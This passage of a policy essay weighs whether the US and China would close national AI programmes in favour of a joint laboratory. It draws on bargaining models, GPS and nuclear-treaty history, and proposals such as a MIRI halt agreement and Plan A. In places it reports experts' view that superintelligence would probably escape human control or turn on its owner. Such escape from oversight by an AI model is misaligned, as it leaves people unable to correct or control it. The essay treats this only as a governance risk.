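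One explanation is that AI might make force usable again. If it could bring about the strategic monopoly that Hendrycks and colleagues describe, nuclear weapons would no longer deter the leader, and k should rise steeply. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) report that Fearon doubts this because he thinks countermeasures could protect nuclear forces in ways that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. They also report other analysts' view that spies would soon erase any lead. But Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than missiles, so governments may disagree about who is ahead, and that fear of a first strike is dangerous in a crisis even when it is unjustified. Similarly, a government that wrongly expects its rival to gain a decisive advantage will refuse to join a shared laboratory just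 as firmly as one that is right.

If a state fears its rival's use of force, the closure of that rival's programme may reassure it more than any payment. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that cooperation can lower the risk of an opponent gaining a decisive advantage. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* finds that a mutual pause is easier to sustain when the winner of a race would gain a smaller advantage over the loser.

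### Inventing AI and using it

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding questions whether inventing a technology first decides a country's rank. His 2024 book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* is about general-purpose technologies such as steam power, electricity and computing. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) list the usual features of a general-purpose technology: many industries can adapt it to their own tasks, it keeps producing gains, and it prompts other inventions that make it more valuable.

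Ding argues that great powers rise by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economies, rather than by dominating the newest industries, as a common account holds. In the late nineteenth century, Germany led in chemicals, but the United States became the leading economy because its manufacturers widely adopted machine tools and interchangeable parts, helped by a large supply of ordinary mechanical engineers. In the 1980s, Japan dominated consumer electronics and memory chips, and many people expected it to overtake the United States. But American businesses adopted computers more widely, and Japan never overtook the United States.

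If AI follows this pattern, a state that closed its frontier programme would lose less rank than realists fear, provided it kept good access to the laboratory's models. The United States and China could keep competing over how well they used the models, and access would then be worth more to them than the dividend. But a state that would suffer less from coming second would also need a larger offer to stop racing.

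The technologies in Ding's cases took decades to spread, and none of them could help invent its own successor. AI's small effect on GDP so far suggests that it too will take time to spread. But in an intelligence explosion, a leader might gain more in a year or two than a follower could by adopting AI, however skilfully. AI may also change military power before it spreads through the wider economy. In a 2023 article, *Engines of Power*, Ding and Allan Dafoe argue that electricity transformed armed forces broadly but slowly, and that AI may do the same. That seems plausible for logistics and manufacturing, but less so for cyberattacks, which need no new factories.

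### Satellite navigation

Governments have already had to decide whether to rely on a valuable system that another state controls. The American military began developing GPS in 1973. In September 1983, after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed off course, President Reagan promised civilian aircraft free use of the signal once it was ready. Later administrations kept it free for civilians worldwide. But the American military kept running the system, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate until May 2000, and could still deny it to an enemy in a particular region. Russia, China and the European Union all paid for their own systems.

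| System | Main dates | Approximate cost | Main stated reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLONASS (Russia) | First launch 1982, full service 1995, restored 2011 | 140 billion roubles (about $5 billion) for the restoration | Military independence from GPS |
| BeiDou (China) | First launch 2000, regional service 2012, global service 2020 | $10 billion, by press estimates | National security and economic development |
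| Galileo (European Union) | Approved 2002, first services 2016 | €10 billion by 2020 | Independence from a foreign military system, and industrial growth |

Russia's decision to rebuild GLONASS is better evidence than the Soviet Union's decision to start work on it in 1976, which proves little because no one had yet offered the Soviets free use of GPS. By 2001 only a handful of GLONASS satellites still worked, while GPS was free and its civilian signal had just become much more accurate. Russia was fairly poor but paid for the rebuild anyway, then budgeted roughly another $10 billion for 2012 to 2020.

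Chinese accounts give a more specific reason for BeiDou. In 1996, the Chinese army reportedly lost track of missiles it had fired near Taiwan and suspected the United States of interfering with the GPS signal. Nobody has confirmed the story, but it illustrates the fear of relying on a system that the United States controls.

Galileo is the most surprising of the three, because most of its backers were American allies. President Jacques Chirac of France warned that without it Europeans would become "vassals" of the United States, and the Pentagon lobbied against it. Besides independence, European governments hoped it would bring jobs and sales.

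Free service did not persuade these powers to do without their own systems, but most countries have never built one. Britain lost access to Galileo's encrypted service when it left the European Union, considered a replacement that might have cost £3 billion to £5 billion, and dropped the idea in 2020. Whether a state pays for control seems to depend on how rich it is, how worried it is and how much the system would cost.

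Frontier AI costs far more than satellite navigation. BeiDou cost about as much over more than two decades as Anthropic spent on computing power in the third quarter of 2026. The fact that three powers were willing to duplicate GPS therefore does not prove that they would duplicate frontier AI at any cost. They also gave up nothing by building their own systems, since they could still use GPS, and many phones now combine all four signals. A state that built frontier AI outside the one permitted laboratory would break the ban and might lose its dividend, its access to the models and its trade. The United States also did not offer anyone a share of income or ownership in return for not building a rival to GPS. However, advanced AI could matter far more than navigation to a state's rank, which makes relying on somebody else's system more frightening.

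China tried buying into a shared system in 2003, when it agreed to join Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation project, and promised about €200 million. The Europeans kept China out of the secure service and later shut its companies out of the main contracts. By 2007 China was launching satellites for the second generation of its own system, BeiDou.

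## When a leader pays a follower to stop

China could leave Galileo because it already had its own satellite programme. A follower's ability to return to its own programme also matters a great deal in *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022), the closest formal study of rewarding a rival for leaving an AI race. The paper models a leader that shares technology with a follower if the follower stops competing. Its title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which helps countries use nuclear technology peacefully and checks that they aren't building bombs. The paper is marked as a preliminary draft, and no later version seems to have appeared.

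### The model

Two states research AI, and the leader starts G discoveries ahead. In each period, a state can do research, which lowers its payoff by 1 and produces a discovery with probability ν. Research can also cause a failure, such as an accident, with probability φ, and any failure lowers both states' payoffs by λ. Technology that the leader passes on carries no such risk, because the leader has already tested it.

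Each discovery brings a benefit of α in every later period. The states split the benefit of what they both know, and the leader keeps all the benefit of what only it knows. If the leader has made A₁ discoveries and the follower has A₂, then in each period

leader's benefit = αA₂/2 + α(A₁ − A₂)

follower's benefit = αA₂/2

The race ends when one state reaches transformative AI. Neither state knows how far off this breakthrough is, but each new discovery at the frontier has a probability θ of being it. The first state to reach it gains τ in every period from then on, and the other loses κ.

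Under the deal, the follower does no research. Whenever the leader discovers something, it gives the follower one older discovery, so the gap stays at G. The leader doesn't share when it reaches transformative AI, since the race is then over. If either state breaks the deal, they permanently go back to competing.

A new discovery is worth α to the leader and sharing an older one lowers its payoff by α/2, so each state ends up α/2 better off. The leader loses less by sharing than it seems to, because in a race the follower would make many of the same discoveries itself, and each would lower the leader's payoff by the same α/2. The leader also becomes certain of reaching transformative AI first, and the expected number of failures halves because only one state is doing research. The follower saves the cost of research but accepts that it will come second.

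### Three gaps

In the main worked example, α is 0.9, τ is 1 and κ is 4. A state that does research has a 0.4 chance of a discovery in each period, and its failures reduce each side's payoff by 0.25 on average. One new discovery in ten is transformative AI, and both states value next period's payoffs at 95% of this period's.

Stafford and Trager report which state would keep the deal at each gap. The sizes of the gains in the table come from solving their model with the same numbers, and are in multiples of the cost of one period's research. The table gives the leader's gain just after a discovery, when the leader is most tempted not to share.

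| Gap | Follower's chance of winning a race | Follower's gain from keeping the deal | Leader's gain from keeping the deal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | −4.1 | 3.1 | The follower races |
| 2 | 24% | 2.2 | 0.8 | The deal holds |
| 3 | 17% | 5.8 | −0.5 | The leader stops sharing |

When the gap is 1, the follower could catch up in a single lucky period. The leader would gladly share technology to remove that threat, but the follower values its one-in-three chance of winning more than anything the deal offers.

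With a gap of 2, the follower's chance of winning a race is low enough that it accepts the deal. It knows that the deal guarantees it second place and that it will lose 4 per period once the leader reaches transformative AI. On average, the technology it receives before then is worth about as much as that loss. But it would probably lose a race as well, so the deal only has to make up for a one-in-four chance of winning. Getting free technology without research costs is enough to do that.

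At a gap of 3, the follower wants a deal even more, but the leader no longer does. The leader would probably win a race anyway, so it prefers to keep its latest discovery to itself and accept a few more accidents.

The pattern depends on α, the everyday value of AI before the breakthrough. With the numbers above, a benefit of 1 per period, starting next period and lasting for ever, is worth 19 today. A period of research costs the follower 1.25, including its own share of the damage from any failure it causes. Even with no hope of winning, it will do research if

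0.4 × (α/2) × 19 > 1.25

which means if α is above about 0.33. Below that, a follower that is far enough behind gives up without being paid. Between 0.33 and 0.5, even a hopeless follower would carry on, but the leader will share technology with it however far behind it is, because the accidents would cost the leader more than sharing does. So a large enough gap still prevents a race. Above 0.5, only a middling gap will do. Above about 1.03, no gap works, because at every gap at least one of the two would rather race. The exact boundaries come from invented numbers, but Stafford and Trager find the same order more generally, provided that discoveries are frequent, transformative AI is probably some way off, and a lot depends on getting there first.

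If κ falls from 4 to 1 in the example, the follower would accept the deal at any gap, but the leader would no longer fear losing enough to offer it. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, by contrast, finds that a mutual pause is easier when the winner's advantage is smaller. The results differ because in a mutual pause the leader gives up its own chance of winning, so a bigger prize makes it more reluctant, whereas in Stafford and Trager's deal the leader keeps the prize and pays to remove a competitor.

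A follower that is close behind may also be the most dangerous one. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds, in a companion model, that if the two states are only moderately hostile, the follower won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. But a capable follower that is very hostile to the leader may gamble on the technology while it is still behind. The leader therefore has the most reason to pay the follower that is least likely to accept.

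### Why technology can work where cash fails

In Stafford and Trager's model, the leader can also pay the follower money to stop its research. The leader keeps making discoveries, so the gap between them grows. This weakens the follower's threat to resume, and so weakens the leader's reason to pay. If the follower eventually falls too far behind to compete at all, the leader can stop paying without consequence.

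The follower can anticipate this, so it would go back to racing just before the payments ended. The leader can anticipate that too, and would stop paying a step earlier. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so even the first payment is not worth making. A single large payment at the start would not work any better, because the follower can take the money and keep racing.

Sharing technology avoids this problem because it keeps the gap between the leader and the follower constant. The follower remains as dangerous as it was at the start, so the leader has the same reason to keep paying.

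Cash can work if discoveries are rare, because the end of the payments may be so distant that the follower doesn't mind, and for some values of the parameters only a cash deal works. Cash also makes an accidental collapse of the deal less dangerous, since the follower has fallen further behind than it would have with shared technology. Sharing technology works and cash doesn't when ordinary advances come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off. AI is advancing quickly at the end of 2026, but nobody knows how far away transformative AI is.

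A dividend is a cash payment of this kind. API access to a model has much the same weakness, because it lets a state use AI without learning how to build it. A state that closed its national programme in return for both would fall further behind the laboratory every year. To preserve the state's threat to resume, the laboratory would have to give it the designs of older models and the methods for training them. The state would also need chips and an intact research team, neither of which Stafford and Trager's model includes.

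But this would partly defeat the ban. If every member stayed one year behind the frontier, any of them could break out from there. The laboratory's founders want the ban to make a breakout slow and difficult, while Stafford and Trager's deal works because the follower can return to the race quickly. Camacho, Garfinkel and colleagues (2025) study a related danger by modelling transfers between two countries that can both spend on arms, where the technology may have both military and civilian uses.

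Members would also have to detect cheating. Stafford and Trager test two cases. In the first, the leader can't see the follower's research, so the follower can secretly work on its own ideas while still collecting the leader's. Some deals then fail, but others survive, especially when accidents are severe or likely, or when transformative AI is far away. In the second, the follower can't see the leader's discoveries, and the leader hands over one discovery at fixed intervals. This can also work, but the deal may break down if the leader makes no discoveries for a while and runs out of things to share, because the follower can't tell this from cheating.

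### What the leader gets

In the model, only the follower stops. The leader compensates it, keeps its own programme running at full speed and reaches transformative AI first. If the United States were the leader and China the follower, the United States would send technology to China and then win the race. A bargain that closes one of two national programmes is very different from a single international laboratory.

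To get such a laboratory, somebody would also have to pay the leader to stop. The follower has little to offer, because its only asset in the model is its threat to compete. The leader would have to give up a probable victory, and in the example winning is worth 5 more per period than losing, for ever. A share of the discoveries won't make up for that, because a leader that keeps going already has them.

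The model fits better once the laboratory exists. If the United States and China have joined for other reasons and the laboratory has taken over their lead, the laboratory is the leader, and a middle power with some ability to build frontier AI is the follower. The laboratory would share older technology to keep that country from trying to compete. Under this model, it has no reason to share technology with a weaker state that would never have competed, however willing that state may be to sign.

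It is less clear whether China is far enough behind to accept payment to stop. The earlier two-state example gave it a 30% chance of leading, while Stafford and Trager's follower would give up a 24% chance but not a 35% one. Nobody fitted either set of numbers to the real countries, so they don't show what China would do, but fairly small changes in the odds can evidently decide whether a follower accepts a deal.

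### The nuclear bargain

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons opened for signature in 1968. States without nuclear weapons promised never to acquire them and accepted IAEA inspections, and the treaty gave them a right to civil nuclear technology. Stafford and Trager use the treaty to test their idea, with civil nuclear technology standing for everyday AI and the bomb for transformative AI.

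The history of the negotiations partly supports them. By the end of 1966 the United States and the Soviet Union had agreed that the treaty should ban transfers of nuclear weapons technology to states without it. Many of those states objected to a permanent division between nuclear haves and have-nots. Some of the objectors were on a 1958 American intelligence list of countries able to build a bomb within a decade. From the second half of 1967 the superpowers revised the draft to say that inspections must not hamper economic development and that members would take part in the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information for peaceful uses. *Into the bargain*, a history of the negotiations, likewise concludes that Soviet-American cooperation was necessary for the treaty but not sufficient, and that the have-nots wrote their own preferences into it.

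The historian Dane Swango, whom Stafford and Trager cite, questions whether this was a trade. He argues that the United States did not feel committed to helping members when it ratified the treaty, and that it also shared nuclear technology with some countries outside it. After India tested a nuclear explosive in 1974, using plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful research, most of the main suppliers began to insist that recipients join non-proliferation agreements. According to research by Rebecca Davis Gibbons, also cited by Stafford and Trager, this persuaded some states to join.

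Stafford and Trager see their middling gap in this history, in which several states were close enough to a bomb to be worth paying, and most were not so close that they would refuse. But the gap doesn't explain very well who signed. India and Israel were close and stayed out, yet West Germany, Italy, Japan and Sweden also had advanced nuclear industries, and all four joined. Three of the four had American protection, and none had to face a threat like India's or Israel's alone.

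Stafford and Trager name Egypt and Ukraine as countries that civil nuclear help apparently persuaded to give up weapons, but don't examine either case in detail. Egypt signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968 but ratified it only in 1981, when it hoped to buy power reactors. Construction of the first, at El Dabaa, didn't begin until 2022, so if Egypt ratified in order to get reactors, it waited four decades for work to start. Gibbons (2021) adds that Egypt secured Russian and Chinese help with El Dabaa while refusing the Additional Protocol, an agreement that allows stricter inspections. Suppliers are less able to attach conditions when they compete for customers. A single laboratory would avoid this problem only if no great power stayed outside and offered AI on easier terms.

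Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its soil after the Soviet Union broke up, though Moscow held the launch codes. In 1994 it agreed to send them to Russia in return for reactor fuel, American money, and assurances from Russia, the United States and Britain that they would respect its borders. Russia seized Crimea in 2014 and invaded on a much larger scale in 2022. By then Ukraine had no warheads to withhold and couldn't quickly have built any. This fits Stafford and Trager's reasoning about payments to a state that has lost the ability to resume its programme, but it makes Ukraine an awkward example of a successful bargain.

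### Did civil help reduce weapons programmes?

In a 2009 statistical study, Matthew Fuhrmann found that countries which received civil nuclear assistance were more likely to start weapons programmes, but that joining the treaty made a country less likely to start one. Brown and Kaplow (2014), in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons*, studied the IAEA's own technical cooperation, the most widely available kind of help, and also found a link between assistance and weapons programmes. This is a problem for a paper whose proposed solution is named after the IAEA.

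Both of Fuhrmann's findings may partly reflect which states sought nuclear aid and which joined the treaty. A government that secretly wants a bomb has an extra reason to ask for reactors and training, and a government with no interest in one loses nothing by joining. Still, the most natural reading is that the treaty made states less likely to seek a bomb, while the aid they received in return made them more likely to. Reactors gave states a reason to keep the treaty, but also some of the skills they would need to break it. Sharing older AI models and training methods would probably do the same.

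Other scholars doubt that civil help is so dangerous. Hymans (2011), who studied Yugoslavia, argues that such help may often hold back a developing country's capacity to build weapons. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* attributes much of the good record of civil programmes to policy, since governments feared from the start that reactors would spread the bomb and acted to prevent it. If that is right, civil help was fairly safe because other governments watched the recipients and were ready to punish them, so the payment can't explain all of the restraint.

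### Protection and pressure

Many of the countries that stopped short of a bomb had stronger reasons to stop than the offer of help with civil nuclear power. Bell et al. (2023) list West Germany, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan among the states that American coercion or persuasion turned away from nuclear weapons. The clearest cases are South Korea and Taiwan, which were both working towards a bomb in the 1970s and depended on the United States for their defence. Washington could threaten to withdraw that protection, which was far more valuable to them than help with power stations. American leverage over civil nuclear programmes also mattered, but it was one threat among several.

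The value of the leader's protection is also hard to measure. In *Article Review Forum 68* (Maddux and Macdonald, 2017), a collection of scholars' reviews of work on American non-proliferation policy, the historian Hal Brands asks how much West Germany and South Korea relied on the American promise to defend them, and how much on the American troops stationed there. If the troops mattered more, a laboratory that offered only a written promise of protection might not persuade a follower to stop.

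The United States also eased its pressure when it had other priorities. It needed Pakistan's help against the Soviet Union in Afghanistan, and Brands quotes Harold Brown, President Carter's defence secretary, as saying that the United States still objected to Pakistan's nuclear programme but would set the matter aside for the time being. Pakistan went on to build a nuclear bomb.

Coe and Vaynman (2015), in *Collusion and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Regime*, combine bargain and pressure in one theory. They argue that most states complied willingly because they preferred a world with few nuclear powers to one with many. A few wanted the bomb regardless, and the United States and the Soviet Union colluded to force them to comply. The bargain and the pressure depended on each other, because the superpowers could police a handful of states but not dozens, and the majority would have been less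 willing to comply if their neighbours had been free to build bombs. On this account, a typical member mainly received its rivals' restraint. Coe and Vaynman find support for the theory in how the superpowers reacted to states that didn't join or comply, and conclude that the treaty has substantially reduced the spread of nuclear weapons.

They think the superpowers began to cooperate because newly nuclear allies, France on one side and China on the other, had become troublesome. Leopoldo Nuti, another of the reviewers, is unconvinced. He thinks Moscow worried mainly about West Germany, and that the superpowers came to terms because each could now destroy the other. In both accounts, the superpowers had their own reasons to limit everybody else's weapons, and nobody had to offer them anything in return.

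This suggests a useful but limited role for benefit sharing in a single laboratory. If payments secured the consent of most countries, the United States and China would have fewer to police. But the two would already have to be working together, and the Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* (2026) warns that growing competition among the United States, China and Russia is eroding even their nuclear cooperation.

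### The states that kept their weapons

The treaty recognised five nuclear powers: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China. All five kept their weapons. They were to make concerted efforts to reduce and eventually eliminate their arsenals in exchange for that recognition, according to the introduction to *The Nuclear Club*. But the treaty committed them only to pursue negotiations in good faith, which Gibbons describes as a "watered down" response to demands for disarmament. France and China didn't join until 1992, even though the treaty would have let them keep their bombs from the start.

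Stafford and Trager say their model does not cover limits on the leader's own use of the technology. Those limits are the hardest part of a plan for a single laboratory. The treaty is evidence that technology, protection and threats together can keep most other states out of a field that a few powers already dominate. The Baruch Plan, the failed American proposal of 1946 to put dangerous nuclear work under international ownership, is a closer precedent for asking the leader itself to stop.

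The two leading nuclear powers, the United States and the Soviet Union, eventually agreed under the START I treaty of 1991 to cut their deployed strategic warheads to about 6,000 each. Each made cuts because the other did the same, and neither offered the other a share of income or a supply of civil technology in return.

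## Shared danger and a rival's restraint

Under START, Washington and Moscow each got a smaller enemy arsenal and a somewhat lower chance of catastrophe. Many advocates of an AI agreement expect the leading states to join one for similar reasons, because they fear a disaster and fear that a rival will develop advanced AI first. If either fear is strong enough, the offer of a share of AI's benefits will hardly affect their decision.

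### Adding danger to the comparison

Let V be the value of everything a state already has. Let r be its chance of losing all of it to an AI disaster if the race goes on, and j its chance of losing it if it joins the laboratory. The break-even share becomes

s* = (N − A − (r − j)V) / M

Suppose V is 1,000 in the units of the earlier example, and joining cuts the chance of losing it from 10% to 2%. The added safety alone is then worth 80 units to the state, more than any dividend in that example. The United States, which needed 36.5% of the laboratory's income when only money counted, would now pay up to 43.5 units to join.

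The result depends entirely on what a government believes about the two risks.

| Risk if it races | Risk if it joins | Gain in safety | US break-even share | China's break-even share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2% | 80 | −43.5% | −61.5% |
| 3% | 1% | 20 | 16.5% | −1.5% |
| 0.1% | 0% | 1 | 35.5% | 17.5% |
| 10% | 10% | 0 | 36.5% | 18.5% |
| 10% | 12% | −20 | 56.5% | 38.5% |

A government that thinks the danger is negligible has only incomes to compare, and the same is true of one that is terrified of AI but thinks a joint laboratory would be no safer. Such a government might even expect the laboratory to be more dangerous, because the laboratory would pool the best researchers, train larger models sooner and have no competitor to notice its mistakes.

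The dividend still matters to a government between these extremes. One percentage point of risk is worth 10 units, or a tenth of the laboratory's income. Without a dividend, the United States would join only if it thought joining cut the risk by at least 3.65 points, but a 20% dividend would lower that threshold to 1.65 points.

A V of 1,000 is probably too low at present. At that value, everything a state has is worth only ten times the laboratory's income, whereas one year of American output is about 200 times the combined annual revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. But that ratio would shrink if AI came to produce most of the world's wealth.

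The figure of 80 units also depends on the assumption that the race resumes if the state refuses. If China had instead stopped for good, whatever the United States did, the United States could carry on alone, certain to lead and with no need to hurry, so its risk might be only 4%. Joining would cut that to 2%, a gain of 20 units, and Washington would again want a dividend, this time of 30%. Most of its safety would come from China's restraint, which it would have even without joining. Each side's promise to stop therefore has to depend on the other's.

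Shared danger makes disputes over rank easier to settle, though not in every case. If the two countries split the laboratory's income equally, China gains 31.5 over its national programme and the United States gains 13.5. An American government with a k above about 0.43 would refuse. If each country also gains 80 in safety, that threshold rises to about 0.84. At a k of 1 the extra safety makes no difference, because such a government sees no benefit in surviving if its rival survives too. Hardly any government can hold that view, which suggests that a k measured in trade disputes is a poor guide to behaviour when survival is at stake.

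### How much risk growth is worth

The economist Charles Jones (2024), in *The AI Dilemma*, asks how much danger people should accept for the sake of growth. In his simplest model, one decision-maker acts for all of humanity. While AI runs, consumption grows by 10% a year, and there is a 1% chance each year that everybody dies. The decision-maker can switch AI off at any time, which ends both the growth and the danger. It is worth continuing as long as

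value of a year of life ÷ a year's consumption < growth rate ÷ annual risk

Jones puts the value of life relative to further consumption at about 6 today, below the threshold of 10, so AI is worth starting. The ratio rises as people get richer, and when it reaches 10 it is time to stop.

How long AI should run depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to wellbeing, AI should run for 40 years, which would raise consumption 55-fold but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. If each doubling adds only half as much as the one before, AI should run for about four and a half years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. If the annual risk were 2%, AI shouldn't run at all in either case. Jones also finds that people in the second case would accept much larger risks if AI lengthened their lives, because extra years of life don't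 lose value the way extra consumption does.

A dividend is extra consumption, so the model gives some reason to expect it to count for more in poor countries. In the first version, a person with typical consumption in a rich country today values a year of life at 6 times what they consume, and would accept an annual risk of up to 1.7% to get AI's growth. Someone with a tenth of that consumption values a year of life at 3.7 times what they consume, and would accept a risk of up to 2.7%.

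But Jones's decision-maker has no rival, whereas a government that followed his rule and switched off its AI would still face the danger from everyone else's AI.

### What rivals know about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models two states competing to build a powerful military technology. Each state chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1, which is its chance of avoiding a disaster if it wins. More safety lowers its performance, and so its chance of winning. A safe victory is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − η to its rival, where η measures enmity, and a disaster is worth 0 to both. The race's decisiveness, m, measures how reliably a small lead in performance brings victory.

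If two states know they are equally capable, each chooses a safety level of 2/(mη) in the model, up to a maximum of 1. With an m of 8 and an η of 0.5, both choose 0.5, and the race has a 50% chance of ending in disaster. If one state instead starts ahead by about half the performance it would lose by going from no safety to full safety, it wins 80% of the time, both states choose higher safety levels, and the chance of disaster falls to 12.5%.

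Learning a rival's capability can therefore make a race safer or more dangerous. States relax when they discover a wide gap and cut corners when they discover they are level. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that the relaxing effect is usually larger, so the race is safer when capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, except when the race is highly decisive. They mention Einstein, who said after the war that he would have done nothing for the atomic bomb had he known Germany would fail to build one.

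This is awkward for an AI agreement that relies on inspections. Inspections reassure both sides while the agreement holds, but if it collapses, each side knows how close the other is, and an intelligence explosion would make any race between them about as decisive as a race can be.

In the model, benefit sharing could also make a race safer. In the evenly matched race above, halving η from 0.5 to 0.25 removes the danger, because neither state minds losing enough to cut corners. A believable promise that the winner will share its gains would lower η, which supports Dennis and colleagues' suggestion that benefit sharing could calm a race. The leader gives up nothing under this promise unless it wins, but by then the loser may have no way to enforce it.

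### A halt without a dividend

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which Aaron Scher and three colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute drafted in November 2025, does not rely on income to persuade the leading states to join. It proposes no joint laboratory. It would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and leave smaller ones unrestricted. People could keep using existing AI.

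Scher and colleagues justify their agreement by the danger of superintelligence. They believe that superintelligence built with present methods would probably escape human control, but they argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They admit that the agreement gives up the American lead, imposes costs on industry and lacks the political support it needs.

The draft assumes that the United States and China won't trust each other, so much of it concerns verification. Governments would find existing AI chips through sales records, power consumption, intelligence work and inspections, then gather them in monitored facilities. They would track new chips from the factory. Better algorithms could make small training runs dangerous, so the draft also restricts some research and uses interviews and whistleblower protections to help expose violations. Washington and Beijing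 could each check compliance independently.

The draft estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would gain perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. The two would therefore need nearly every other state to join. The draft suggests attracting those states with benefits, namely security and access to AI infrastructure, and using sanctions where that fails.

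In the invented example, the United States would lose its national programme, worth 41.5, in a halt and gain only safety. It would agree if the halt cut its risk by 4.15 points, only half a point more than it needed to join a laboratory that paid it no dividend. If the danger is large enough to justify closing the national programmes in favour of a laboratory, it probably justifies closing them without one.

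### The threat of sabotage

A state may also stop because its rivals won't let it finish. Hendrycks and colleagues call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear deterrence. If one state makes a bid for AI dominance, its rivals have reason to disable the project, because it could release an AI that nobody controls if it fails, or leave them at the winner's mercy if it succeeds. Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage is easy enough that the leading powers are already in this position.

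The threat of sabotage lowers the value of a national programme. Suppose there is an even chance that sabotage prevents either state from leading, so that each gets only the 15 units a follower gets. The American break-even share falls from 36.5% to 20.75% and China's from 18.5% to 11.75%. Together they need about a third of the laboratory's income, down from 55%. This applies even to a government that isn't worried about losing control of its own AI, as long as it believes its rivals are worried about what it might do.

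But Hendrycks and colleagues want each state to refrain from a bid for dominance while continuing to compete in AI chips, weapons and the wider use of AI. They do not propose a single laboratory. If deterrence worked, the leading states could keep their programmes below the level that provokes an attack, and would have less need for a joint laboratory.

Deterrence also requires both sides to recognise a forbidden project. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, which criticises a related scheme, points out that radar can detect a missile launch, whereas warning of a dangerous AI advance might come from a panel of experts who disagree. A government could then attack a harmless project by mistake, or use the danger as a pretext to damage a rival's economy.

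### What Plan A offers

The most detailed proposal for a bargain based on shared danger is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario published in July 2026 by the group behind the forecast *AI 2027*. It recommends that the United States and China jointly slow AI so that superintelligence arrives in 2040, about a decade later than it otherwise would. Companies in both countries keep developing AI, but they publish their research and work in data centres that the other country's government can audit. The two governments raise a common ceiling on capabilities, then hold it for years at roughly the level of the best human experts.

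The blogger Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, explains the reasoning in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*. America can slow down without letting China overtake it. China has similar worries about losing control, and an enforced tie would improve its position because it is behind. Other countries agree to follow the rules in return for data centres in their territory, access to the models and a share of future AI wealth. Alexander calls including them a nice gesture but not strictly necessary, because they couldn't do much with AI anyway.

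Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* reports how the world's AI computing power would be divided.

| | Before the deal | In 2040 |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 80% | 35% |
| China | 8% | 20% |
| Rest of the world | 12% | 45% |

Forethought estimates that total computing power would grow about 10,000-fold from 2030 to 2040. On those figures, the United States would have more than 4,000 times its original computing power, but its advantage over China would shrink from ten to one to less than two to one. This is a clear example of Grieco's concern that a large absolute gain can come with a relative loss.

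The AI blogger Dave Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, thinks this would prevent a deal. He argues that even if both countries fear a catastrophe, that doesn't settle which of them keeps the lead. Plan A would give Beijing access to algorithms and time to catch up, which makes it attractive there but unacceptable in Washington, while a deal that preserved the American lead would look to Beijing like containment.

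Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, partly concedes the point. Replying to the critic who doubted that China would fall behind, he wrote that the side losing the race generally has more reason to want a deal. To see why in the example, suppose there is a 10% chance that the winner uses its lead to take everything the loser has. China, with a 70% chance of losing, faces a 7% risk, and removing it is worth 70 units. The American risk is 3%, worth 30. Removing the risk would more than compensate China for closing its programme, but the American gain would fall a little short of the 36.5 units that the United States needs. Washington would also need to fear an accident or receive some payment.

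Kokotajlo thinks it should have that fear. In an interview, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), he draws a comparison with the nuclear treaties, in which the leading power also restrained itself. He says a nuclear arsenal is very unlikely to turn on its owner, but under current conditions an advanced AI more likely than not would.

The fear would also have to last. Under Plan A, each country puts its new data centres where the other can destroy them, so that cheating gains nothing. Forethought doubts that the threat would be credible. If America cheated, China could punish it only by setting off a process that would also destroy China's own data centres and much of both economies. A government would do that only if it was still convinced that a fast intelligence explosion was intolerably dangerous, and presidents and public opinion change.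 According to Friedman, the project's own analysis puts the chance that the agreement collapses or is seriously impaired within ten years at roughly 48%.

Plan A also differs from a single laboratory in that Kokotajlo wants many companies in many countries to reach the frontier. He thinks a monopoly on advanced AI would itself be terribly dangerous. People who agree that the race must slow down can still disagree about whether one laboratory would make them safer.

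### The ozone treaty

A leading state has acted in response to danger before. In the 1970s and 1980s, scientists found that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), used in refrigerators, aerosols and foam, were destroying the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to freeze CFC production at 1986 levels and halve it by 1998, according to a summary by the Clinton White House. Later amendments turned the cuts into a phase-out.

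The official American estimate, the EPA's *Regulatory Impact Analysis* (1988), was extremely favourable. It compared the effects on the United States up to 2165, in 1985 dollars. Most of the benefits came from preventing deaths from skin cancer.

| | Benefits | Costs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the protocol | $3,575 billion | $21 billion | 170 |
| The United States acts alone | $1,373 billion | $21 billion | 65 |

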